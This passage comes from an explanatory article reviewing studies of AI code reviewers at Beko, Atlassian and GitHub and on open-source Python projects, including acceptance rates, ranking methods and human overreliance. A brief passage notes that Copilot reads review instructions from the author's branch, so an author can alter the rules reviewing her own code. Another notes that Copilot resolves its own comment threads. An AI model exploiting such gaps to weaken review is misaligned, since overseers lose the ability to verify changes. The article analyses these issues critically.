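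The reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft also risked frustrating a colleague, who would have to read and answer whatever they posted, whereas nobody was waiting for the laboratory reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 19% reported that code authors could get frustrated with poor AI comments. The trial shows no clear sign that reviewers were stricter when they posted under their own names. Ubisoft's reviewers did so and Mozilla's didn't, but both groups accepted about the same share of AI comments. The two organisations differed in too many other ways for this to be a proper test.

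So we can't conclude from the 89% and the 8% that the laboratory reviewers were gullible or that RevMate's users were careful. The many rejections show that experienced reviewers are willing to turn down AI comments on code they know. But we don't know whether those reviewers searched the rest of the pull request less thoroughly, because nobody had planted faults for them to find.

### Later experiments on checking

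The experiment by Singh and colleagues, which included incorrect revisions, is still the most direct test of whether developers accept wrong suggestions. Other recent experiments cover parts of the same question, such as how long people look at AI code and how well they find faults in it.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which passages had the label between participants. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. They spent about 5 more seconds on a 6-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 more seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage.

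Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data didn't confirm this. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read code line by line than when they skim, and the jumps were the same length with and without the label. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, which could account for some of the additional time. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it isn't clear whether looking longer improved the reviews.

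An earlier eye-tracking study, Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), did measure performance. In it, 28 developers checked and repaired code from Copilot, but only half were told where it came from. Those who were told did better, but they had a higher workload and relied more on Copilot. The others often failed to recognise the code as AI-generated. Labelling AI code may therefore help people check it, though this is tentative with 28 participants.

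Labels can also influence reviewers' verdicts. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four security flaws. Both fixes came from AI models and passed the relevant tests. After participants had chosen one, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Most ignored the information, but there was a tendency to switch to the supposedly human fix, and some participants admitted to the bias. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), by contrast, telling reviewers that the author had used AI didn't affect their ratings of code with planted bugs, although the author's seniority did.

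Knowing the code seems to matter more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which 35 participants looked for small faults introduced into programs. They found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They also took longer to find each fault in the AI-assisted code than in their own, and longest in the unfamiliar code. A reviewer is usually closest to the third case, where participants missed about a third of the faults even though finding them was their only task. The author of an AI-assisted pull request starts with an advantage over the reviewer, but a smaller one than if she had written the code by hand.

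Outside experiments, people often decide very quickly. *An Eye for AI* recorded programmers' eye movements as an assistant suggested code while they typed. They never looked at about half of the suggestions, looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds each, and used fewer than a quarter of those. Rejecting a suggestion does little harm beyond the interruption, so the risk lies in the few that people accept. Of the 116 respondents to the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had at some time accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers come from the same person's memory, so the link may partly reflect how people like to describe themselves.

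Being confident that code is secure doesn't replace checking it either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which those who used an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Another experiment, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences in security on a single task, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

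All of these experiments were short, and people may check less as they get used to a tool. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Over the same period, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. The typical AI pull request didn't get bigger, and the change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which makes it less likely that the cause was newer agents writing better code.

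The study plausibly interprets this as habituation under a growing workload, but reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent handles well and given it more of those. Approvals and comments can't distinguish between these explanations. The number of faults that got through would be better evidence. Developers don't seem to know how to deal with overreliance. The ones Newman and colleagues surveyed offered helpful strategies for every other severe challenge of using AI in review, but not for this one.

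## Two companies that post AI comments directly to authors

At Mozilla and Ubisoft, AI comments went to a human reviewer first, and more than nine in ten never reached the author. Beko, a home-appliance maker, and Atlassian, a software company, let an AI reviewer post directly to the pull request. Authors at Beko marked 73.8% of the AI comments as resolved, while authors at Atlassian changed the commented line after 38.7% of them. Pull requests took longer to close at Beko after the AI reviewer was introduced, but Atlassian reports that its pull requests closed faster. Much of the difference comes from how each company measured the results.

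### Beko's required labels

*Automated Code Review In Practice* covers three software projects at Beko. The company adapted an open-source reviewer from Qodo, ran it on GPT-4 and had it comment on every new pull request. The tool posted an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, at a cost of about 48 cents. Human reviewers could still add their own comments. The data include 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which came after the projects adopted the tool between November 2023 and April 2024.

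From late May 2024, authors had to label every comment before a pull request could close. The options were "Resolved" for a suggestion they had implemented, "Won't Fix" for one that was faulty or impossible to implement, and "Closed" for one they had left for some other reason. Authors labelled 1,408 AI comments on merged pull requests, marking 73.8% as "Resolved" and most of the rest as "Won't Fix". The resolved share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

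The researchers acknowledge that some authors may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they hadn't implemented. They also counted 88 commits between the AI comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human had commented, for a total of 157 commits against about 1,040 resolved comments. One commit can deal with several comments, and the count may cover only some of the pull requests, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the labels. Alenezi's warning that Google's 7.5% isn't by itself a count of repairs also applies to Beko's 73.8%.

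In a survey of 22 Beko developers, 14 saw a minor improvement in code quality. Ten thought the tool sped up development and three thought it slowed it down. Some complained of suggestions outside the scope of their task, and one said each fix set off another review with mostly redundant comments. Another worried that reviewers would stop looking, assuming that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". One survey answer can't show how often such errors of omission happened, and the study didn't count the faults that got through review.

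### Closing times and the mix of projects

The average time to close a pull request at Beko rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, or by 42%. The three projects didn't all move in the same direction:

| | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments per pull request before | Human comments per pull request after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
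| Project 2 | 6 h 06 min | 3 h 07 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The researchers suggest that authors needed the extra time to deal with AI comments as well as human ones. That may explain the results for Projects 1 and 3. But the overall average also depends on each project's share of the pull requests, which seems to have changed a lot. Calculated from the averages in the table, Project 2's share fell from about 66% before the tool arrived to 19% afterwards. Project 1's share rose from 29% to 66%, and the share from Project 3, by far the slowest, rose from about 5% to 15%.

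With the original mix, the later closing times would have given an average of about five hours:

0.29 × 4.6 hours + 0.66 × 3.1 hours + 0.05 × 30.9 hours ≈ 4.9 hours

That is shorter than the average before the tool. The calculation is rough, because it uses rounded figures and assumes that the closing times and comment counts cover the same pull requests. Still, the 42% increase is poor evidence that AI comments slowed Beko down as a whole. A safer conclusion is that two projects got slower and one got faster. Much of the later data also comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

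In Project 2, the time to close a pull request halved and human comments fell by more than three quarters. These figures would look the same whether the AI reviewer had taken over routine remarks that colleagues used to make or human reviewers had begun to skim, as the survey respondent feared.

### How Rovo Dev chooses its comments

Atlassian makes Bitbucket and the work-tracking tool Jira. It tested its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, on its own engineers before releasing it generally in October 2025. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe a year of internal use in more than 1,900 repositories, during which it generated over 54,000 comments. A new pull request goes through these steps:

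1. *Generation.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, receives the diff, the pull request's title and description, the linked Jira issue and Atlassian's review guidelines. It writes candidate comments for particular lines, some with code that the author can apply with a click.
2. *Fact check.* A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judges whether each comment fits the code change and discards those that don't.
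3. *Ranking.* A third model, the comment ranker, estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to a code change.
4. *Posting.* Comments that score above a threshold appear on the pull request.

Atlassian built the ranker by further training ModernBERT, an open-source language model suited to classifying text, on about 53,000 past Rovo Dev comments. Each comment had a yes-or-no label for whether the author later changed the commented line. The ranker gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Atlassian chose the threshold through A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users.

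For the online shop's line `if total > 50:`, the process might go like this, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.4:

| Candidate comment | Fact check | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An order of exactly 50 misses the discount. Use `>=`." | passes | 0.62 | posted |
| "This line needs a semicolon." | fails | none | discarded |
| "Could this be cleaner?" | passes | 0.08 | withheld |
| "Move the discount rules to a module that other pages can share." | passes | 0.27 | withheld |

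The ranker uses only the text of the comment. It would give the first comment 0.62 even if the line already contained `>=`, so keeping out false comments depends mainly on the fact check. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues nevertheless advise other developers to give priority to the ranker, because removing it greatly changed how often Rovo Dev's comments resembled those of human reviewers, while removing the fact check barely changed this. That is a weak basis for the advice, since they also warn against using resemblance as the only measure of usefulness. The fact check let some false comments through, and one engineer complained that the AI had mistaken JavaScript for PHP.

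Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When the company extended Rovo Dev to all repositories, the share of comments followed by a line change dropped from about 40% to 33%. Retraining the ranker on the larger dataset brought the share back up. Replacing the model that wrote the comments caused no similar drop, even though the ranker had been trained only on comments from the old model.

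### Why 73.8% and 38.7% measure different things

The 38.7% comes from one week in July 2025. By the same measure, authors at Atlassian changed the line after 44.5% of human comments.

Beko counts a comment as accepted if the author marks it "Resolved", while Atlassian counts it if the commented line later changes. Suppose an AI comment on the discount asks for a test with an order of exactly 50. The author adds one in a separate test file and chooses "Resolved". Beko would count this comment as accepted, but Atlassian would not, because the commented line stayed the same. If she instead chose "Won't Fix" but later renamed `total` on that line, only Atlassian would count the comment as accepted.

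Beko's researchers also left out comments that never received a final label, many of which had arrived after the pull request closed. Atlassian had already removed the comments that its ranker predicted authors would ignore, and the Beko study describes no comparable filter.

The comparison with human comments is more useful than either percentage alone. Rovo Dev's comments led to line changes almost as often as colleagues' comments did. Beko can't make this comparison because it introduced the labels after the tool. The gap was much larger in open-source projects. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, used language models to judge whether later edits had addressed a comment. They found that developers had addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from four AI tools, most of which ran on older models than Rovo Dev.

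Some of the line changes at Atlassian will have been unrelated to the comment. When Google's AutoCommenter team compared versions of the code, half of the tool's comments no longer applied to the final version. The team inspected 40 of these cases, and the author had fixed the problem in 80% of them (*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*). If the same share held at Atlassian, its 38.7% would fall to about 31%, though counting fixes made on other lines would raise it.

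### Slower at one company, faster at the other

Beko compared pull requests from before and after the tool arrived. Atlassian mainly compared 43,633 pull requests that had Rovo Dev comments with 42,981 from the same months and repositories that didn't. The median time from opening to merging was 31% shorter with AI comments, at 14.4 hours compared with 20.7. Human reviewers also left 36% fewer comments on pull requests with AI comments, an average of 2.87 compared with 4.45.

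Pull requests were not assigned to these groups at random. Rovo Dev starts on every new pull request, so those without AI comments are presumably ones where it failed to run or had nothing to post. Pull requests with less to criticise should merge quickly, but these took longer and drew more human comments, so the group may include many large or unusual changes that the tool couldn't handle. Atlassian has also described the comparison as one between pull requests "resolved by the code reviewer agent" and those resolved by humans. A group selected that way would leave out pull requests that needed no fixes, which are probably the fastest.

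The drop in human comments is also hard to attribute to the tool. Atlassian tested Rovo Dev on 1,468 older pull requests that human reviewers had commented on. It made a comment that matched a human one in meaning and approximate place in only 7% of them. If AI comments so rarely match human ones, they can't have directly replaced 1.6 human comments per pull request. Either the two groups differed from the start, or reviewers wrote less for another reason, such as trusting the AI to have covered the code. The paper treats fewer comments as a lighter workload for reviewers, but it doesn't measure how long they spent reading or what they missed.

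A second analysis avoids the problem of choosing between pull requests. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tracked weekly figures for the enabled repositories over the 52 weeks before the tool's wide release and the 24 weeks after it. Closing times and human comments both fell by a statistically significant amount. This is better evidence, but the analysis has no comparison group of repositories that never got the tool, so it can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes at Atlassian in 2025, including other AI tools.

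Different working habits may partly explain the contrast. Pull requests at Beko usually closed within hours and drew few human comments, so the AI reviewer could save little waiting time and gave authors more comments to answer. At Atlassian, pull requests often stayed open for most of a day, and an immediate AI comment lets the author fix a problem before a colleague reviews the code. Project 3 at Beko doesn't fit this explanation, since its pull requests were slow to close before the tool was introduced and even slower afterwards. The companies also report different statistics. A few pull requests left open for days can raise Beko's averages but hardly affect Atlassian's medians.

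Everyone who wrote the Rovo Dev paper works for Atlassian, which sells the tool. Atlassian's marketing page *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* reports a larger reduction, 45%, for the team that built it. Beko was only a user of the tool it studied. Four of the study's eight authors worked at Beko, one as a manager, but the university researchers wrote the results and discussion.

Randomised experiments are better evidence, but the two available ones had different results. Google found that AutoCommenter had no detectable effect on how long reviews took, though that tool comments only on coding practices. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened the average review time by 23%. A company adopting such a tool therefore has some reason to hope for faster reviews, but not enough to count on Atlassian's 31%.

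### What ranking by past acceptance rewards

Atlassian trains its ranker to predict line changes and uses the rate of line changes to judge whether Rovo Dev has improved. A higher rate shows that the ranker has become better at predicting what authors will edit, but not necessarily that the comments have become more valuable.

Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, sorted 4,000 Rovo Dev comments by type. Authors changed the exact line after 43.3% of comments on readability (such as confusing names or unused variables), 41.9% of those on bugs, 36.2% of those on maintainability and 28.6% of those on design. The difference between readability and bugs could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that authors prefer petty comments to serious ones. But a ranker trained on line changes would have little basis for placing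 comments on bugs above comments on bad names.

Design comments have a clearer disadvantage, partly because of how they are measured. An author who moves the shop's discount rules to another module may leave the commented line unchanged or postpone the work to a later pull request. Either case would train the ranker to treat such comments as failures. The categories are also rough. A language model assigned them and agreed only moderately with human annotators. "Maintainability" combines security problems with missing documentation, so the study can't show how often authors act on security warnings.

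Choosing which comments to post requires an estimate of how much each problem matters, which a yes-or-no label doesn't provide. Suppose the ranker gives a score of 0.6 to a comment suggesting a clearer variable name and 0.25 to a warning that two customers can buy the last item at the same moment. Acting on the first saves later readers two minutes, and acting on the second saves ten hours of repairs and refunds. If the scores are accurate, posting the first saves an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes, and posting the second saves 0.25 × 600 = 150 minutes. A threshold of 0.4 would post the first and withhold the second.

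Among AI comments specific enough to act on, Sun and colleagues found that authors addressed 23% of those consisting mostly of code, compared with 4% of those with no code. For human comments, the figures were 90% and 71%. Replacement code saves the author work, though problems that fit in a few lines may also be easier to explain. Either way, a ranker trained on acceptance will tend to favour comments with a short, local fix. Newer contributors addressed about 16% of the AI comments, compared with about 3% for the most experienced.

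Some of the training labels are probably misleading. One Atlassian engineer called a comment a good suggestion that was incorrect but "highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself". If the engineer then added an explanatory note to that line, the incorrect suggestion would have counted as a success in the ranker's training data. Developers' written replies, which other researchers have used to predict rejection, could help identify such cases.

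Withheld comments never get a label, because authors never see them. If the first ranker wrongly withheld a certain kind of warning, the next one would have few examples showing that such warnings are useful. Atlassian could check a sample of the withheld comments, as Google did for AutoCommenter, or post a small random share of them and see what authors do.

ByteDance applies the same principle to whole rules. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, note that its reviewer retires rules that are precise but ignored. This removes correct remarks that nobody needs, but also correct ones that developers find inconvenient. A rule can also look useless because the situation it covers hasn't come up. At the Japanese company GA technologies, Asada and colleagues traced 464 review rules over 65 days and found that only 94 had produced a comment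 with a recorded code change. Of the other 370, 205 never prompted a comment.

According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, Rovo Dev concentrates on the issues developers most often act on, which leaves human reviewers free for higher-level improvements. There is some support for this in a sample of 300 internal pull requests, where Goldman and colleagues classified 18% of the AI's comments as being about bugs, compared with 6.5% of human comments.

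The arrangement depends on human reviewers still looking for problems the ranker holds back. They see only the posted comments, so they can't tell whether the AI found nothing else or found something and gave it a low score. A reviewer who reasons like the one in the Beko developer's warning could be wrong even when the AI has spotted the fault, because the ranker may have withheld the bot's comment.

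## Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source Python projects

Beko and Atlassian each studied the one AI reviewer they had installed. Open-source projects on GitHub publish their review threads, so outsiders can compare several tools. Cynthia and colleagues compared 54,713 comments from GitHub's Copilot, the AI code editor Cursor and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Developers resolved between 55% and 73% of the comments, depending on the tool. The data also provide evidence on whether developers act on AI comments more often when the comments include a suggested change.

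### How Copilot reviews a pull request

The pull request's author or a colleague picks Copilot from the list of reviewers, or the project sets it to run on every new pull request. Copilot reads other files in the project for context and posts comments on particular lines, often with suggested changes. It can now run builds, tests and short scripts to check the code, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

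Copilot users can choose how thorough a review should be. GitHub estimates that a "Lite" review costs $0.05 to $1 and a "Balanced" review, the default, $0.25 to $5. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a "Max" review runs eight AI agents on the same pull request and combines their findings. In November, GitHub announced an "Adaptive" setting, which lets Copilot pick the level based on how complex and risky it judges the change to be (*Copilot code review*, 2026). If Copilot underestimates the risk, a dangerous change gets only a quick review, though each review shows which level Copilot picked.

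Pull request authors can apply the suggested changes themselves or click "Fix with Copilot" to have a separate Copilot agent write the fix. They can also reply to a comment, but GitHub warns that only people, not Copilot, see the replies. When Copilot reviews a pull request again, it may repeat a comment that someone has already resolved or downvoted.

Copilot follows review instructions stored in the project's repository, and it reads them from the author's branch. This lets people test new instructions before merging them. It also lets an author change the rules Copilot uses to review her own code, so a colleague who relies on that review should check whether the pull request edits the instruction files. GitHub tells users to validate Copilot's feedback carefully and to add a human review.

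### How GitHub judges the comments

GitHub tracks how often developers give Copilot's comments a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether they resolve the flagged issues before merging. By March 2026, Copilot was commenting in 71% of its reviews and averaging about 5.1 comments per review. One change to a more advanced model raised the rate of positive feedback by 6% but made reviews 16% slower, which GitHub considered worthwhile.

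GitHub argues that these signals help ensure that faster merges come from "confident fixes, not less scrutiny", but they can't distinguish the two. A developer who applies a wrong suggestion without reading it may click thumbs-up and close the thread, just as a careful developer would after applying a correct one.

In September, GitHub reported that using several agents in Lite reviews increased the number of comments developers addressed per review by 47% for high-severity comments, 31% for medium and 11% for low, while reducing the cost of each review by about 8%. Separating comments by severity is better than treating them all alike, as Atlassian's ranker does. But the number of addressed comments per review can rise even when developers address a smaller share of them. For example, if a reviewer goes from 10 comments with 4 addressed to 15 with 5 addressed, the number addressed rises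 by 25% while the share falls from 40% to 33%.

Since the same update, Copilot has resolved a thread itself when it reviews a pull request again and finds that a new commit has addressed its comment. A resolved thread should now more often mean that the problem was fixed, but the AI reviewer that raised the problem also determines whether it is fixed. In the earlier example of the quantity box, Copilot might resolve the thread because "-3" now raises an error, even though an order for zero items still goes through. Anyone who uses thread status to measure acceptance will now have to separate the threads that Copilot resolved from those that people resolved.

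### Which projects and which comments

Cynthia and colleagues found 1,246 Python projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users), 1,000 pull requests and 50 contributors. Of these, 1,120 had a pull request from after December 2024, and in 342 of those, at least one of five AI reviewers had commented. Anthropic's Claude and a coding agent called Devin had posted only 28 and 50 comments, so the team dropped both, which left 341 projects. The team identified AI reviewers by their account names, so it may have missed some that post under other names.

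The paper limits its analysis to pull requests created up to December 2023, which can't be right because GitHub only started building Copilot's reviewer in 2024. GitHub opened the reviewer to all Copilot subscribers in February 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and made it generally available in April (GitHub, *Copilot code review now generally available*, 2025). In the paper's reference list, the sampled pull requests are dated 2024 and 2025. The intended cutoff was probably December 2025, since the team collected the data in early 2026 and wanted to allow a year after Devin's arrival in December 2024.

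If so, the comments and the resolution rates below come from an older version of Copilot code review. GitHub announced the redesign in March 2026 in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*.

| AI reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Resolution rate | Functional defects among resolved comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 33,265 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 4,554 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
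| Codex | 2,267 | 1,242 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Copilot's share of all resolved comments is 85%, because it wrote most of the comments. The abstract incorrectly gives this share as 72.9%.

The ranking doesn't show that Copilot's comments are better, because the tools comment on different things. As the last column suggests, Cursor and Codex report mostly faults in what the program does, while Copilot also comments on documentation, naming and alternative ways to write the code, which developers resolve more readily. Cynthia and colleagues also use a broader measure, counting a comment as useful if a person closed its thread or gave a reply such as "fixed". By this measure, 67% of comments about the program's behaviour were useful, compared with 74% of those about how easy the code is to read and maintain. Cursor comments almost entirely on behaviour, so its 67.2% is about what one would expect.

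Codex's rate is well below that figure. The reason can't be determined from the study, because the published rates don't compare the tools within the same projects. Projects handle review threads differently, and one that requires every thread to be closed before a merge will have a high resolution rate whatever its developers think of the comments.

### Comments with a suggested change

Slightly over half of the comments contained a suggested change. Developers treated these as useful more often:

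| | Useful | Not useful | Share useful | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a suggested change | 22,463 | 7,295 | 75.5% | 3.08 |
| Without | 15,117 | 8,289 | 64.6% | 1.82 |

The odds are the number of useful comments divided by the number of others. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

3.08 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 1.69

The share of comments that are useful rises from 64.6% without a suggestion to 75.5% with one, an increase of 11 percentage points, or about 17%. The odds ratio of 1.69 compares odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean that comments with a suggestion are 69% more likely to be useful.

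Cynthia and colleagues then fitted a regression that also controlled for each comment's length, its kind of explanation, and a language model's ratings of its clarity, relevance and conciseness. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.68). The adjusted ratio would raise the share for comments without a suggestion from 64.6% to about 75%. That is a gap of 10 points instead of 11, so differences in length and writing quality explain very little of it.

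The association is reliable but weak. Cramér's V, which measures how closely two categories are associated on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.12. For a two-by-two table, squaring V gives the share of the variation that one category accounts for, which is about 1.4% here. The best guess about any comment's outcome is "useful", whether or not the comment includes a suggestion. The difference is statistically significant largely because the study has more than 50,000 comments.

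Even together, the features predict little. The regression has an AUC of 0.58, which means it scores a randomly chosen useful comment above a randomly chosen other comment 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other factors must mostly determine what happens to a comment, perhaps whether it is correct, how busy the author is or what the project expects. The results also mainly describe Copilot, because there were too few comments from Cursor and Codex for separate models to work.

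### Does the button cause the difference?

Easy problems are more likely to get a suggested change, and developers are more likely to fix them with or without a button. In the online shop, fixing the missing discount on an order of exactly 50 takes a one-character change, so an AI reviewer can easily supply the replacement line. Preventing two customers from buying the last item at the same moment may require changes to several files, which won't fit in a suggestion block. If the author fixes the discount and postpones the other problem, only the comment with the button leads to a fix, but she might have made the same choices without the button.

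The study's counts show some of this sorting. About 67% of comments on readability and maintenance had a suggested change, compared with 42% of those on the program's behaviour. Within each category, suggestions are associated with a rise of 13 points for comments on behaviour (from 61% to 74%) and 7 points for the rest (from 69% to 76%). The paper prints 67% for the last starting figure, but its counts give 69%. If comments with and without suggestions had the same mix of subjects, the overall gap would still be nearly 10 points, so the difference in subject accounts for only about one point. These two categories are too broad to settle the matter, though, since the missing discount and the simultaneous purchase both count as problems of behaviour.

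Such associations can be misleading. In the same regression, comments that explained their reasoning were less likely to be useful (odds ratio 0.59), a slightly stronger association than the one for suggested changes. Only 653 comments had no explanation, and 89% of these dealt with simple matters such as documentation, layout and names. The comments without an explanation had a success rate of 84%, which Cynthia and colleagues sensibly attribute to their subject rather than the missing explanation. The same reasoning applies to suggested changes, yet they call these "the primary driver" of usefulness.

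There are other possible causes. A model may include replacement code only when it has correctly identified the problem. Also, an author who clicks to apply a suggestion is already looking at the thread, while one who types the fix in her own editor has to return to the page to close it. In that case, the button would increase closed threads without increasing fixes.

GitHub could test whether the one-click button leads to more fixes by having Copilot write its comments as usual, then hiding the suggestion block in a random half of the comments that have one. The problems would be equally hard in both halves on average, so a difference in how many get fixed would be due to the button. The experiment should also count the wrong suggestions developers apply, because the button makes those easier to apply too.

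A plausible guess is that suggested changes help somewhat, because they save typing, but by less than 10 points. The 75.5% is not the share of suggestions that developers applied. By Zhong and colleagues' stricter test, open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of AI suggestions.

### Why threads stayed open

Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved. Only 1,056 of these drew a reply, 655 of them from the pull request's author, so in most cases nobody recorded a reason. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the authors' replies and sorted them:

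| What the reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The author had accepted the comment | 114 |
| The code was like that on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was incorrect | 67 |
| The author disagreed or questioned the claim | 39 |
| The matter needed more discussion | 36 |
| The author passed the work to an AI agent or a colleague | 31 |
| The author postponed the change | 25 |
| The author accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
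| The code already contained the fix | 12 |
| The comment wasn't worth acting on | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

In 64 of the 112 replies defending a deliberate choice, developers cited circumstances that the AI reviewer couldn't see. In 37 they explained that the flagged behaviour was intended, and in 11 they expressed a preference. For example, when the AI pointed out that an alert took a while to disappear, the developer replied that the team wanted it that way. Sun and colleagues found much the same in an earlier study of other tools, where 32 of 50 replies to comments that hadn't led to a change defended the existing code.

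A model that reads more of the project should make some of these mistakes less often. In one thread, the developer had to point out that the supposedly missing check was "4 lines above", which the current Copilot ought to detect. Reading more code won't help when developers haven't written down the reason for a choice. GitHub advises teams to record such reasons in an instruction file that lists intentional patterns for Copilot.

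Some replies were less patient. The paper takes its title from a developer who answered a Copilot comment with "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". The developer had read the comment, judged it wrong and refused it. A refusal like this lowers the tool's acceptance rate, but it is also what should happen when a developer checks a comment that is wrong.

The 114 accepted comments show that the resolution rate misses some acceptances. In 78, the developer agreed or reported making the change, and in the other 36, a later commit had addressed the comment. If the same proportion held for all unresolved comments, about 3,800 more would count as accepted, and the overall rate would rise from 71% to 78%. That assumption is generous, because people who reply are probably more likely to have acted.

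The 71% rate also includes comments that developers dismissed by closing the thread, and the data are from before GitHub began collecting reasons for closing. Cynthia and colleagues read discussions from unresolved threads but not a matching sample from resolved ones, so the size of this error is unknown. It could be larger than the other error, because there are two and a half times as many resolved comments as unresolved. If developers had closed a quarter of the resolved threads without a fix, the rate would fall to about 54%.

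### Who resolves the comments

Cynthia and colleagues also divided each project's developers into a core group, the fifth with the most experience writing and reviewing its pull requests, and a peripheral group. They looked only at comments that the pull request's author had resolved. Core developers resolved 78.1% of these for Copilot, 58.4% for Codex and 54.6% for Cursor. Core developers resolved the majority in every category, especially comments on design, documentation and naming. Peripheral developers resolved a relatively larger share of the comments on functional defects.

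The study gives each group's share of all resolved comments but not the share of its own comments that it resolved, so it doesn't show that experienced developers are more willing to accept AI comments. Core developers write more pull requests, so they presumably receive more comments. If a core developer resolves 30 of 100 comments and a newcomer resolves 6 of 10, the core developer accounts for 83% of the resolved comments, although the newcomer accepts twice as large a share. Sun and colleagues compared rates and found that authors new to a project acted on AI comments about five times as often as the most experienced ones.

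The replies in unresolved threads fit that pattern. Core developers defended a deliberate choice in 81 of their 284 replies (29%), compared with 31 of 186 (17%) for peripheral developers. Core developers wrote 72% of these 112 replies, a figure misreported in the paper's summary as the share of comments that core developers rejected for this reason. Peripheral developers more often accepted the comment but left the thread open, in 32% of their replies compared with 19% for core developers.

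Newcomers may accept more suggestions because their code has more to fix. They may also not know the project well enough to object. For example, a newcomer may accept a change to an odd-looking line that somebody wrote on purpose, when a core developer could have told the AI reviewer why it was there. The thread would still count as a success. Neither study checked how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason for a human reviewer who knows the project to read what newcomers have accepted.

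### An earlier study of GitHub Actions

Sun and colleagues studied an earlier generation of AI reviewers, which projects install through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated tasks. In January 2025 they selected 16 of these tools. They found 178 projects that had set one up and had at least 50 pull requests, and collected 22,326 comments. In 37% of these projects, the tool had never posted anything.

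To measure acceptance, the study narrowed the data to 4,486 English comments from four tools on merged pull requests and added 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. One language model judged whether each comment raised a specific problem that the pull request's author could act on. A second read the later edits to the file and judged whether they addressed the problem. On a sample of 150 comments from files that later changed, the models agreed with human judges about 91% of the time on whether the pull request's author had addressed a valid comment.

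This is a much stricter test than a closed thread. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used tool, 84% of the comments were on files that nobody edited again before the merge, so those comments can't have led to edits in those files. Among comments specific enough to act on, pull request authors addressed about 9% of the AI's and 79% of those by humans. The contrast with Copilot's 72.9% reflects newer tools, different projects and a different measure, but the two studies don't show how much each contributes.

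Sun and colleagues concluded that pull request authors acted more often on comments that were short, contained code, referred to a specific block of changed lines and came from a review someone had requested. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

*Code in the comment* has the best support, because the rate rose with the proportion of code in both AI and human comments. This agrees with the result on suggested changes but has the same weakness. Easy fixes are easier to write out as code, so the ease of the fix may explain the higher rate.

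*A specific block.* The two tools that comment on particular blocks did better overall than the two that comment on whole files. But the tools also used different models. Among comments specific enough to act on, authors addressed these shares:

| Tool | Comments on | With GPT-3.5 models | With GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | a whole file's changes | 5.5% | 16.4% |
| code-review-gpt | a whole file's changes | not used | 1.1% |
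| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | a specific block | only 4 comments | 25.8% |
| ai-codereviewer | a specific block | not used | 7.1% |

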